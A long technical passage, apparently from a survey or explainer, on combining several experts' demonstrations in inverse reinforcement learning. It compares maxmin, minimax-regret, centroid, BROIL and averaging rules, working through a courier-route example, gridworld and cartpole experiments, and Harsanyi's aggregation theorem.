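Rewards close to zero cause a related problem. If the couriers' weights can each be anything from 0 to 1, the joint set includes the zero reward, and maxmin can't rank the routes. Minimax regret still can, because every route has zero regret under the zero reward, so including it doesn't change any route's largest regret. C's largest regret is 0.75, when time has weight 0.25 and quiet has weight 0. A and B each have a largest regret of 2, so minimax regret picks C.

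Minimax regret is sensitive to large rewards instead. Doubling a reward doubles every policy's regret under it, so the rewards with the largest weights tend to determine which policy is chosen. Without an upper limit on the weights, the largest regret can be infinite. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* notes that a worst-case regret rule needs a bounded set, such as rewards between −1 and 1, and that it isn't clear what bias this choice introduces. Minimax regret needs only the upper limit, but maxmin also needs a normalisation that keeps rewards away from zero.

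Minimax regret is also harder to compute. The best achievable value is a convex function of the weights, so finding a policy's largest regret means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) addresses this by building on a method that finds the policies optimal for at least one reward.

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions. A simulated user answered yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward was above some level, and the agent recomputed its policy after each answer. The minimax regret policies lost much less under the true reward than the maxmin policies did. Some of this advantage may have come from better questions, because the most successful version also used its regret calculation to choose them. That version found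 a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when about 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

The courier example shows how so much uncertainty can be harmless. When the robot knows only expert 1, it could ask whether t is at least 0.625. If so, A is best throughout the remaining range, and if not, C is. Either answer reduces the largest regret to zero, even though a "yes" leaves 60% of the range.

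### Replacing the set with one reward

Planning for a single reward is simpler than planning for a set, and according to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. In their experiment, an imaginary person, Alice, assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the agent must estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback it could still have been anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint of that range, 0.2, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice could fall at one end and be wrong by as much as 1.64.

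The reward that minimises the worst error can lie outside the set of remaining rewards. For example, if the shortfall of the courier on route C is known to be between 1 and 2, the weight t is either between 0.125 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 0.875. The weight with the smallest maximum distance from these values is t = 0.5, which is inconsistent with the courier's behaviour.

Kim and colleagues choose a representative reward by contrasting the experts with a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. Among the rewards in the joint set, they pick one that maximises

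r·(average of the experts' d − the baseline's d),

where d is again the discounted share of time spent on each state–action pair. As long as some reward in the set separates the experts from the baseline, this excludes uninformative rewards that give both the same value. There may still be several maximisers.

If there is no natural baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest using a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. This fails in the couriers' town. Choosing randomly among the three routes gives average totals of about (6.33, 6.33), better than the couriers' average of (6, 6), because the random policy sometimes takes C. The difference between the random policy and the couriers' average is the same at every t, so the rule doesn't favour any weight.

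Suppose the baseline is instead a bad detour with totals (1, 3). The couriers beat it by 5 on time and 3 on quiet, so the gap is 3 + 2t and the rule selects t = 0.625. If the detour's totals are (3, 1), the rule selects t = 0.375. Neither detour is good enough to affect the joint set, but switching between them moves t from one end of the set to the other, because the objective is linear and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. Unrelated policies also often tie at corners. At t = 0.625, for example, the robot could take A, which is worth only 5 if t is really 0.375. Kim and colleagues suggest extra constraints that would help, including a penalty on rewards that make behaviour no expert showed appear optimal, and information about which experts perform better.

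Their experiments are encouraging despite this weakness. In the portal test, where each demonstrator knew only one portal, they measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the selected reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A constant reward would get zero, the best possible score, so the result depends on the baseline having ruled out such rewards. A second test is harder to pass with an uninformative reward. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers checked how often the learned model, a fine-tuned language model, rated a correct response above one with at most one mistake. The rate rose from about 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five, compared with 50% for a constant reward.

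*Generalizing Behavior* uses the centroid of the set, meaning the average of the rewards in it. There is a good reason to do so. For any weighting of the rewards,

average regret of μ = average best achievable value − (average w)·μ.

The first term doesn't depend on μ, so the policy that minimises average regret is the optimal policy for the average reward. If only average regret matters, the set can therefore be replaced with its centroid without changing which policy is best. For expert 1 alone, the centroid is t = 0.6875, where A is worth 7.5 and C is worth 7. For both couriers it is t = 0.5, where C is best.

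However, the average depends on how we weight the rewards, and equal weights can favour some policies. If every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A and B are each optimal 37.5% of the time and C only 25%. The paper proves that the common choice of a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 can have the same effect. It proposes a different region of rewards, with limits on the values and advantages that each reward produces, so that every deterministic policy is optimal on an equal share of it.

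With this region, the centroid has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal and deterministic, then in each state the expert visited, the expert's action gets a reward of 1 and every other action gets 0. The agent therefore tries to repeat the expert's actions wherever it can. In one of the paper's simulations, the expert moves right across a grid and stops. The agent then works in a grid where the arrow actions are reversed, and it tends to choose the expert's actions even though they now move it the other way. This is a mistake if the expert wanted to reach a particular place.

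The formula also covers only one expert. Averaging the two couriers' separate centroids would give A and B a reward of 0.5 each and C a reward of 0, so the robot would never take C. With the centroid of the joint set, the robot would take C.

Both worst-case rules also choose policies that are optimal for some reward in the joint set, but knowing that reward may not be enough to identify the policy. In the table above, the mixture of A and C is optimal at t = 0.625, and so are A and C on their own. An agent that knew only this weight could choose any of them, with a largest regret of anywhere from 1.2 to 3, and could not calculate how much it might be losing.

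### Putting probabilities on the rewards

Sometimes we have reason to think some rewards are more likely than others. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the true one. The agent infers a probability distribution over true rewards, then plans cautiously using samples from it. Huang and colleagues argue that their method is more robust because it assumes no distribution. They also suggest that inverse reward design may be too pessimistic, since it picks the worst reward separately for each step or trajectory, while their method applies a single reward to the whole task.

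Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose the degree of caution. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk),

where conditional value at risk is the average value over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. With λ = 1, the agent maximises the average value. With λ = 0, only the bad outcomes count, and as their share shrinks to zero the rule approaches maxmin over the rewards that have positive probability.

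For the robot that knows only expert 1, suppose every t from 0.375 to 1 is equally likely and we look at the worst fifth of outcomes. Route A averages 7.5 overall and 5.5 in its worst fifth, while C is always worth 7. BROIL therefore selects A when 5.5 + 2λ is more than 7, that is, when λ is above 0.75.

Brown and colleagues demonstrate the effect of λ using the example of a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. The cost of doing nothing is uncertain, and is more likely to be very high as a machine ages. An agent that maximises average value never replaces parts. One that considers only the worst 1% of outcomes always replaces them in the oldest machines, and sometimes does so earlier. Intermediate values of λ lead to slightly lower average value but much better results in bad cases.

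Another version of BROIL measures each policy's value relative to the demonstrator's. In a grid with white and red cells, a single demonstration showed some preference for white but not how bad red was. This version avoided red cells when λ was small and took a shortcut through them when λ was larger. BROIL beat a risk-neutral method and an older maxmin method on average and worst-case performance, but the comparison used the distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised for, which gave it an advantage. The maxmin method also differed from Huang and colleagues' because it was designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals, which made its behaviour highly random. The experiment therefore can't show how cautious the intersection method would have been.

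BROIL needs a probability distribution, and its guarantees are only as good as that distribution. If the distribution comes from treating each demonstration as independent evidence, a hundred more couriers on route A would make high values of t much more likely without changing the joint set. Spreading probability evenly over the joint set avoids this but requires choosing a weighting, which was also the difficulty with the centroid. Finding the distribution can also take a lot of computation, because standard methods solve the decision process repeatedly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions and to environments with unknown dynamics.

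### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

Brown and colleagues include the method of Huang and colleagues among those that optimise for the worst case without balancing it against the average. They argue that this can lead to overly cautious behaviour, such as a self-driving car never merging onto a busy highway. Regan and Boutilier make the same criticism of maxmin in general.

One reply is that more experts will solve the problem. As the set of rewards consistent with all the experts shrinks, the highest value the agent can guarantee never falls, and the smallest maximum regret it can achieve never rises. With expert 1 alone, maxmin picks C, which looks overcautious and may lose 3. After the agent sees expert 2, maxmin still picks C, which is now optimal under every remaining reward.

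Adding experts doesn't help if they don't rule out any of the remaining reward functions, as with a thousand more couriers who take A or B with a slack of 2. Even when new experts do shrink the set, the change may not affect the choice of policy.

More experts also can't help with a feature that none of them could influence. Suppose the robot moves to a town where one route is worth 7 and another is worth 7.5 + g, where g is the weight on gravel. No courier in the old town ever encountered gravel, so g can be anything from −1 to 1, and adding couriers there wouldn't narrow that range. Maxmin chooses the route without gravel, because it is worth 7 and the gravel route could be worth only 6.5. Minimax regret chooses the gravel route, because it is at most 0.5 worse than the other route, while the route without gravel could be 1.5 worse.

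Whether maxmin is too cautious here depends on how much harm gravel could do. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that sees an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or go around, but the vacuum faces much less risk. The limits on g ought to reflect this difference. If gravel could be as bad as −10, both rules would favour the route without it, but a minimax regret agent that can randomise between routes would still take the gravel about 14% of the time, in case it turned out to be good. For a hazard that could destroy the robot, most designers would probably prefer maxmin.

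The joint set can also become too small. If one slack is too small, or the experts want different things, each new constraint can exclude the true reward while making the guarantee look stronger. For example, the route with totals (9, 6) appeared to guarantee 7.125, but expert 2 would get only 6.6 from it if their t were 0.2.

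## Computing the maxmin policy, and the tests of it

Huang and colleagues treat the search for a maxmin policy as a zero-sum game. The agent picks a policy with feature totals μ, and an adversary picks reward weights w from the joint set. The agent receives w·μ, which the adversary tries to make as small as possible.

For example, suppose that route C closes for repairs, and that the robot has recordings of expert 1 only, from when C was still open. With a slack of 2, they allow every t from 0.375 to 1. A route's value is linear in t, so the adversary can always do its worst at one end of the range:

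| Robot's route | Value at t = 0.375 | Value at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 6 | 6 |

The standard way to solve a zero-sum game is to write out a table like this and find the best mixture of its rows. Here the best mixture is the fair coin, which guarantees 6.

For most tasks the table is far too large. It needs a row for every deterministic policy, and a 50-by-50 grid with four moves in each cell has 4²⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵, such policies. It also needs a column for every corner of the joint set. There may be exponentially many corners, and the agent has no list of them because it can access the joint set only through the membership test.

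### A linear program over feature totals

The number of policies matters less than it seems to, because a policy's value depends only on its k feature totals. The agent can therefore look for the best totals first and work out a policy afterwards:

maximise z

subject to z ≤ w·μ for every w in the joint set, where μ is achievable by some policy.

This linear program has only k + 1 variables: the k totals in μ and the guaranteed value z. In the example, the constraints are z ≤ 0.375μ₁ + 0.625μ₂ and z ≤ μ₁, and μ must lie on the line from (10, 2) to (2, 10). The solution is μ = (6, 6) with z = 6.

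Two difficulties remain. There is one constraint for every w in the joint set, and it isn't obvious how to check whether a policy can achieve a given μ. Huang and colleagues deal with both by building a separation oracle for the whole program. Given a proposal (μ′, z′), the oracle works as follows:

1. Check whether some policy achieves μ′. If none does, answer "no" and return a half-space that contains every achievable μ but not μ′.
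2. Find the weights w′ in the joint set that give μ′ its lowest value.
3. If z′ is at most w′·μ′, answer "yes". Otherwise answer "no" and return the constraint z ≤ w′·μ, which the proposal violates.

For example, if we propose route A with a guarantee of 7, the worst weight is t = 0.375, where A is worth only 5. The oracle returns "no" and the constraint z ≤ 0.375μ₁ + 0.625μ₂.

The ellipsoid method can solve the program using this oracle. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every solution and uses the oracle to test the centre. If the centre fails, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the boundary the oracle returns, encloses the rest in an ellipsoid of smaller volume, and tests the new centre. It repeats this until it finds a solution or establishes that none exists. Step 2 of the oracle uses the same method on the joint set, with the membership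 test as its oracle.

Step 1 is less straightforward, because an ordinary solver finds the best policy for a given reward but can't check whether a given μ is achievable. Huang and colleagues use the equivalence of separation and optimisation, a classic result from combinatorial optimisation. If we can efficiently maximise any linear function over a polytope, we can also efficiently test whether a point belongs to it. To test μ′, we search for weights under which μ′ is worth more than the best policy. If such weights exist, no policy achieves μ′. When the weights we try don't meet this condition, the solver's answer narrows the search.

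With C closed, the robot cannot achieve (8, 8), because at t = 0.5 that would be worth 8 and the best route is worth only 6. To test (6, 6), we look for a t that makes it worth more than every route. At t = 1 the solver returns A, which is worth 10. (6, 6) is worth more than A only if 2 + 8t < 6, so t must be below 0.5. At t = 0.3 the solver returns B, and (6, 6) is worth more than B only if t is above 0.5. No t meets both conditions, so the robot can achieve (6, 6).

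The failed search also provides a way to turn the totals back into a policy. Whenever the oracle accepts μ′, μ′ is a weighted average of the totals that the solver returned during the search. Here the solver returned the totals for A and B, and solving a small linear program shows that the agent should mix the two with probability one half each.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, an algorithm can compute the maxmin policy in polynomial time, given a polynomial-time separation oracle for the consistent-reward set and an exact polynomial-time solver for ordinary decision processes. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in the number of bits needed to describe the environment and its features. This is far better than searching 10¹⁵⁰⁵ policies, but it is still slow, because one ellipsoid method runs inside another and calls the solver at every step.

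### A shortcut for small, known environments

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of a small environment doesn't need the oracles. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, some maxmin policy uses fixed action probabilities in each state, so the agent doesn't need to choose among several policies at the start.

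By the minimax theorem, the maxmin value is the lowest optimal value of any reward in the joint set. The function v from the linear program of Kim and colleagues can stand in for the optimal value, so one program is enough:

minimise E[v(s₀)] over all w in the joint set and all v

subject to v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

With C closed, v must be at least 2 + 8t and at least 10 − 8t, so its minimum is 6, at t = 0.5. Planning for t = 0.5 alone wouldn't determine the robot's policy, because A and B tie there. But a linear-program solver also returns a multiplier for each inequality, and these multipliers are the discounted visit counts of a maxmin policy, here one half for A and one half for B. Huang and colleagues' approach has the advantage of needing only a solver, which can itself learn by trial and error in an environment whose transition probabilities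 are unknown.

A more common shortcut, used in much of the work on robust decision processes, gives the wrong answer. It lets the adversary choose the worst reward separately in each state, so that the agent can plan one step at a time. Suppose the robot meets two kinds of day equally often, and takes A on one kind and B on the other. Its average value is 6 at every t. An adversary who could choose t = 0.375 on the A days and t = 1 on the B days would reduce this to 3.5, although no single t does so. Gadot and colleagues prove that the step-by-step method in effect replaces the reward set with the smallest set containing it that allows such separate choices. This set can be much larger than the original, which makes the agent too cautious.

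### Follow the perturbed leader

For practical use, Huang and colleagues propose a simpler algorithm based on follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method from online learning. The agent and the adversary play the game repeatedly, and each responds to what the other has done so far, with some random noise added. To run it for T rounds:

1. Set the noise range. Every noise term will be a random number between 0 and k√T.
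2. Start with any policy and any weights from the joint set.
3. In each round, add up the weights that the adversary chose in earlier rounds, and add a noise term to each of the k sums. Solve the decision process with the result as the reward. The solution is the agent's policy for this round.
4. In the same round, add up the feature totals of the agent's earlier policies, and add new noise to each. Find the weights in the joint set that give the result the lowest value. These are the adversary's weights for this round.
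5. After T rounds, choose one of the agent's T policies at random, each with equal probability, and follow it to the end.

Suppose C is closed and the robot starts on A. The adversary responds with t = 0.375, where A is worth least. After several such rounds, the accumulated weights favour B, and the robot switches to it. Once the robot has taken B often enough, the adversary moves to t = 1, which eventually sends the robot back to A. Over many rounds, the robot takes each route about half the time, which is the maxmin policy.

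The noise makes each player harder to predict. Without it, a player would choose based only on past rounds, and an opponent who knew the rule could win every round. With five features and 5,000 rounds, each noise term is at most about 354, while a sum of past weights can reach 5,000, so the noise matters most in the early rounds.

Other methods of this type would be impractical here. Multiplicative weights, a well-known alternative, would have to store and update a number for every pure strategy, so a single round would take exponential time. Follow-the-perturbed-leader needs only the best response to a sum. The solver can find this for the agent, and finding it for the adversary requires a search over the joint set using the membership test.

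To see why the average policy does well, let B be a bound on regret in the online-learning sense, meaning how much more a player could have gained over all T rounds by making the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let μₜ and wₜ be the choices in round t. Then:

1. The adversary's regret is at most B, so the agent's T policies together earn at least Σ wₜ·μₜ − B under any fixed weights in the joint set.
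2. The agent's regret is also at most B, so Σ wₜ·μₜ is at least what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same weights, minus B.
3. Against any sequence of weights from the joint set, the best fixed policy earns at least T times the maxmin value.

Dividing by T, the average policy's worst-case value is at most 2B/T below the maxmin value. The known regret bound for the method gives B = k²√T (3 + 2√ln(1/ξ)), and this leads to Theorem 2. For any ξ between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the policy's value under every weight in the joint set is at least

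maxmin value − k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T.

For five features and ξ = 0.05, which gives a probability of at least 90%, the numerator is 25 × (6 + 4 × 1.73), or about 323. Reducing the error to 0.1 therefore requires √T to be about 3,230, so T is roughly ten million rounds. Halving that error takes four times as many rounds.

Even this is optimistic, because the proof assumes that each policy's feature totals sum to at most k. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Huang and colleagues use in their gridworld, a single total can reach 20. Multiplying all the totals by 1 − γ = 0.05 satisfies the assumption, but an error of 0.1 on that scale is an error of 2 in the original units. Reducing the error to 0.1 in the original units would take about four billion rounds.

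In their main gridworld test, Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds and averaged only the last 2,500 policies, although the theorem covers the average of all of them. After 5,000 rounds, the theorem's error term is about 4.6. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each cell has one terrain, the terrain contributes between −1 and 1 to a policy's rescaled value, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this point. The algorithm may still converge much faster than its worst-case bound, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

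### When the solver is only approximate

Both theorems assume a solver that always finds the best policy. For large or continuous tasks, the solver may miss the optimum by η, and this error affects both players.

The agent's side is easy to fix, since following an approximately best policy adds only a small error in each round. The adversary's side is harder because the membership test also uses the solver. With an approximate solver, the rewards that the test accepts may not form a convex set, which the ellipsoid method normally relies on.

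Huang and colleagues show that the ellipsoid method still works. Suppose the adversary is looking for weights that bring the agent's value down to some target. When the test rejects a candidate, it returns a half-space that contains every truly consistent reward, so the ellipsoid keeps them all. The adversary can stop once the test accepts weights that reach the target. If the ellipsoid becomes too small before then, no consistent reward reaches the target. By trying a series of targets, the adversary finds weights at least as damaging as the worst consistent ones. It then multiplies them by ε/(ε + η), which makes them consistent and changes the value only slightly.

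The resulting policy satisfies the bound in Theorem 2 with an extra error of 4c, where c is a number the designer chooses. For the adversary's side, the solver must be accurate to within

η = cε/(2k²T − c).

With five features, a slack of 0.5, 5,000 rounds and c = 0.1, the allowed error is about 0.0000002. It shrinks with more rounds or less slack, and is zero if any expert's slack is zero. Reinforcement learning on a continuous task can't normally guarantee such precision, so in practice this result explains why small solver errors need not ruin the method, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

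### The gridworld test

In the first experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target worth 10. Each cell has one of several terrains, and each terrain has its own penalty per step. A single expert, with a declared slack of 0.5, demonstrates on a 10-by-10 grid that contains four terrains in equal shares, with penalties drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. The agent must then cross a 50-by-50 grid in which a fifth terrain, which the expert never encountered, covers 20% of the cells.

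Huang and colleagues compared the maxmin policy with a baseline that knew the true penalties of the first four terrains and guessed a penalty between 0 and 1 for the fifth. Across 100 runs with the same expert, whose penalties for the first four terrains were 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the baseline often crossed the fifth terrain. The maxmin policy never entered it and used the other four in proportions close to the expert's.

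In a second version, the agent had a 10% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. The maxmin policy kept the agent further away from the unknown terrain, because a random move could take it there. The agent couldn't avoid the terrain completely, but entered it much less often than under the baseline.

These results confirm that the algorithm finds the kind of policy it should, even with far fewer rounds than the theorem requires, but they are weaker evidence that the policy is good. No demonstration constrains the fifth weight, so a maxmin agent will avoid the terrain unless doing so loses too much reward, just as it avoided the gravel in the courier example. A conference reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper also observed that the agent avoids states with new features because they could be arbitrarily bad.

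The baseline was also easy to beat on this measure. It guessed a higher reward for the fifth terrain than for the worst known terrain half the time, and a higher reward than for the best known one 10% of the time, so it would naturally cross the fifth terrain in many of those runs. The comparison reports the share of each journey on each terrain rather than the reward, so we can't tell how much reward the agent lost by taking detours, or how much it would have lost if the unknown terrain had been harmless. Huang and colleagues also kept only maps on which the agent could reach the target under every reward in the joint set, which may have excluded maps where extreme caution would have stopped it from reaching the target.

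In the paper's test on a larger problem, with 25 features on a 50-by-50 grid, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds. This took an average of 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, or about ten seconds per round. Theorem 2's error term would still be around 450 at that point, so convergence was much faster than the bound suggests. At ten seconds per round, ten million rounds would take over three years. For speed, these runs used a cutting-plane method instead of the ellipsoid method. Both methods narrow a region with successive half-spaces, but the cutting-plane method is usually faster in practice.

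### The cartpole test

The second experiment, on cartpole, is the only one with two experts. There is a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow one to the right. The agent earns 1 for every step it keeps the pole up. The cart can pass through either block, but each step spent there changes the reward by an amount unknown to the agent.

Expert A trained with only the blue block present, which subtracted 2 from the score for each step spent on it. Expert B trained with only the yellow block, which added 2 per step. Expert A scored more than 450 per episode, so if it kept the pole up for 500 steps, it spent fewer than 25 of them on the blue block. Similarly, expert B's score of over 1,000 means it spent more than half its time on the yellow block.

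Huang and colleagues then had the agent balance the pole with both blocks present and tested its policy for 2,000 episodes. With expert A's demonstrations alone, the agent stayed in a narrow range slightly right of centre, avoiding both blocks. Those demonstrations gave evidence that the blue block was harmful but no evidence about the yellow one. When the researchers added expert B's demonstrations, the agent used a wider range that extended further right, onto the yellow block.

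Adding the second expert made the agent less cautious, as the theory predicts. Expert B's behaviour would be hard to explain if the yellow block carried a substantial penalty, so its constraint ruled out the reward functions that had kept the agent away. But a maxmin agent doesn't necessarily learn how valuable the block is. If the block's worst remaining weight is close to zero, the agent can treat it as harmless and has little reason to stay on it, even though the block gives a reward of 2 per step.

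The solver was Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that learns the long-run value of each action. According to the paper, Q-learning didn't necessarily find the best policy, so the theorems don't cover this test. The test does show that the algorithm can produce sensible behaviour on a continuous task.

The experts don't really contradict each other in this test, because expert A's demonstrations constrain the weight of the blue block and expert B's constrain the weight of the yellow one. An agent that copied their pooled recordings might also have moved to the right. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their method with pooling or voting in either this test or the gridworld.

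Another reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked how the method would compare experimentally with earlier apprenticeship learning algorithms, which also use demonstrations and linear rewards. Huang and colleagues reply in the published paper that a direct comparison is impossible because those algorithms need the same environment for training and testing, whereas all the paper's experiments change the environment. That explains why these experiments lack a comparison, but another experiment in an unchanged environment could have provided one.

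### Larger models and neural rewards

The reviewer who asked about comparisons also doubted that the method would scale, because each round calls the solver many times. A call takes a fraction of a second in a small grid, but for a language model it could require a complete reinforcement learning run.

Learning the whole set of consistent rewards also takes too much data when there are very many states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves this for the set of rewards under which an expert is exactly optimal, even in linear decision processes, where the transition probabilities have a simple form. The paper's alternative, the CATY-IRL algorithm, classifies one proposed reward at a time as compatible with the expert or not. It does this efficiently in linear decision processes, although the paper describes their assumptions as too strong for many real applications. Follow-the-perturbed-leader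 also works with one reward at a time, so it may avoid the need to learn the whole set, but it would still need a fast solver.

Gadot and colleagues keep the worst-case guarantee in larger problems by using a simpler reward set. They consider all rewards within a distance α of a central reward r₀. If distance is the ordinary Euclidean one and d holds the policy's discounted visits to each state–action pair, the policy's worst-case value is

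r₀·d − α‖d‖.

The agent can improve this quantity by gradient methods, without searching for the worst reward. The penalty is larger for policies that keep visiting the same few states, because the adversary can concentrate its reductions in reward there. A joint set is a polytope rather than a ball, so a designer would have to enclose it in a ball first. The guarantee would still hold but would be lower, because the ball contains rewards the experts had ruled out.

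Kim and colleagues take a different approach and give up the worst case. They train one neural network for the reward r and another for the function v by minimising a loss with three terms:

loss = −r·(d̄ − d_base)

+ λ₁ × average over experts i of h((1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r·dᵢ − εᵢ)

+ λ₂ × average over recorded pairs (s, a) of h(r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)).

Here dᵢ, d̄ and d_base are the estimated shares of time that expert i, the average expert and the baseline policy spend on each state–action pair. The function h turns a violation into a penalty, for example by squaring positive violations and setting the rest to zero. The first term steers the optimisation towards rewards that separate the experts from the baseline. The second penalises rewards under which an expert falls short by more than that expert's slack, and the third penalises values of v that are too low to be an upper bound on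 the best achievable value.

The method can train on a fixed set of recordings and never solves the decision process. Each update needs only a batch of recorded steps, as in ordinary neural network training. However, the method loses several guarantees as a result.

The learned reward may lie outside the joint set, because a penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. In their language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and every slack to 0.1. If every expert's shortfall is 0.2, twice the permitted amount, the average penalty is only 0.01. A violation of this size improves the objective whenever it increases the gap between the experts and the baseline by more than 0.01. A larger λ₁ reduces the problem but may make training harder.

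The third term also covers only actions that appear in the recordings. With route C open again, the two couriers' recordings contain A and B but not C. At t = 0.5, v = 6 is high enough for both recorded routes, so both couriers look perfect, although C is worth 7. With a slack of 0.5 the true joint set is empty, but this check would accept every t from about 0.47 to 0.53. The designer would get no warning of the contradiction, because it depends on route C, which neither courier took.

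Kim and colleagues don't prove that training converges, and the loss is generally not convex with neural networks. In the theory all rewards sum to one, but the network only keeps each reward between 0 and 1, so a slack of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in both cases. The output is also a single reward rather than a maxmin policy. An agent that plans for this reward has no guarantee about its value under the other rewards that fit the experts, even if training satisfies every constraint.

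Kim and colleagues tested the neural version only in the test with five arithmetic tools, since they solved their gridworld problems exactly with a linear program. For the tool test, they used a variant of the loss that needs only one network. It replaces r and v with the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. An expert's shortfall is then the average of this gap over its own actions.

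Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 2,000 tasks that each require a chain of one to five tool calls. The demonstrators wrote a placeholder for any tool they didn't know, while the baseline wrote the placeholder every time. Training ran on a single graphics card. They didn't train a policy with the learned scores, because that would have made the scores themselves harder to judge. The improvement they found with more demonstrators shows that the penalised loss can combine partial knowledge, but not that an agent trained on the learned scores would behave well.

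## What averaging does with the same demonstrations

Averaging is a more common way to combine experts than intersection. An agent can average the experts' behaviour or their rewards, and the two give different results even in the courier's town.

Suppose expert 1's weight on time is 0.8 and expert 2's is 0.2. A robot that averages their behaviour takes A half the time and B half the time. This mix is worth 6 on average at every t, while C is worth 7, so both experts would prefer C. A robot that averages their weights plans for t = 0.5 and takes C. Averaging the weights gives the robot a new objective to optimise, so it can choose an option neither expert demonstrated, which it can't do by averaging their behaviour.

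How often the robot tosses the coin also matters. Suppose a street has a depot at each end. Expert 1 always drives to the western depot, and expert 2 always drives to the eastern one, each covering the whole street. In the merged recordings, half the drivers at every house go west and half go east, and behaviour cloning learns those odds for each house. A robot that starts in the middle, ten houses from either depot, therefore wanders back and forth and takes 100 moves on average to reach a depot. If it tossed the coin once at the start and copied the chosen expert all the way, it would take ten. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues likewise distinguish averaging whole trajectories, which gives the average of the experts' returns, from averaging their actions in each state, which can give much less.

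Both kinds of averaging depend on how many experts there are of each kind:

| Method | One courier of each kind | Four of the first kind, one of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Average the behaviour | A or B, 50% each | A 80%, B 20% |
| Average the weights | t = 0.5, so C | t = 0.68, so A |
| Intersect, slack 2 | t from 0.375 to 0.625, so C | the same |

With averaged weights, the robot switches from C to A once there are three couriers of the first kind for each of the second. The joint set doesn't change, because the extra couriers only repeat a constraint. The number of couriers seems relevant to the robot's choice if the four are people whose wishes it serves, but not if they are drivers from the one depot that installed recorders.

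The robot also doesn't observe the weights 0.8 and 0.2. Even if both couriers are flawless, expert 1's route shows only that t is at least 0.625, and expert 2's that t is at most 0.375. The average of one weight from each range can be anything from 0.3125 to 0.6875, so the robot could take any of the three routes. The result therefore depends on which of the rewards that fit each expert's route the learning algorithm picks, and on how it scales them. If the algorithm returned expert 2's weights three times as large, the average would correspond to t = 0.35, and the robot would take B.

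### Harsanyi's argument for adding rewards

Despite these problems, there is a strong theoretical argument for adding the experts' rewards. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities under three conditions. Applied to a robot and its experts, they are:

- each expert's preferences over lotteries follow the axioms of expected utility,
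- the robot's preferences follow them too, and
- the robot ranks X at least as high as Y whenever every expert does.

The robot's reward is then a weighted sum of the experts' rewards, with no negative weights, apart from a constant that changes no decision.

When rewards are linear and the robot's weights lie outside the set of weighted sums of the experts' weights, some change in the feature totals makes no expert worse off but lowers the robot's reward. For example, if two couriers put weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on time, every weighted sum corresponds to a time weight t between those values. A robot with t = 0.9 would refuse to give up one unit of time for six units of quiet, because 0.1 × 6 is less than 0.9, even though both couriers would accept the trade.

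The intersection method can violate the third condition. If two couriers both have t = 0.9 and take A, a slack of 2 leaves every t from 0.375 to 1 in the intersection, and the maxmin rule selects C, even though both couriers value A at 9.2 and C at 7. The rule guards against weights that neither courier has, because the robot can't rule them out. If the robot knew their weights and averaged them, it would take A.

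Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle how much each expert should count, so the problems of headcount and scale remain. Its second condition can also be disputed. With t = 0.8 and t = 0.2, routes A and B and a fair coin between them all give the two couriers a total of 12, so an equally weighted sum can't separate them. Someone who cares about fairness might still prefer the coin, since it gives both couriers the same chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. A robot that maximises the worse-off courier's expected value chooses the coin, because it raises that value from 3.6 to 6, and so the robot violates the axioms. In any one town, its choice still maximises some weighted sum, but the weights change with the routes available.

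### Experts whose rewards scatter around one true reward

Averaging has its best case when the experts want nearly the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that expert i has weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

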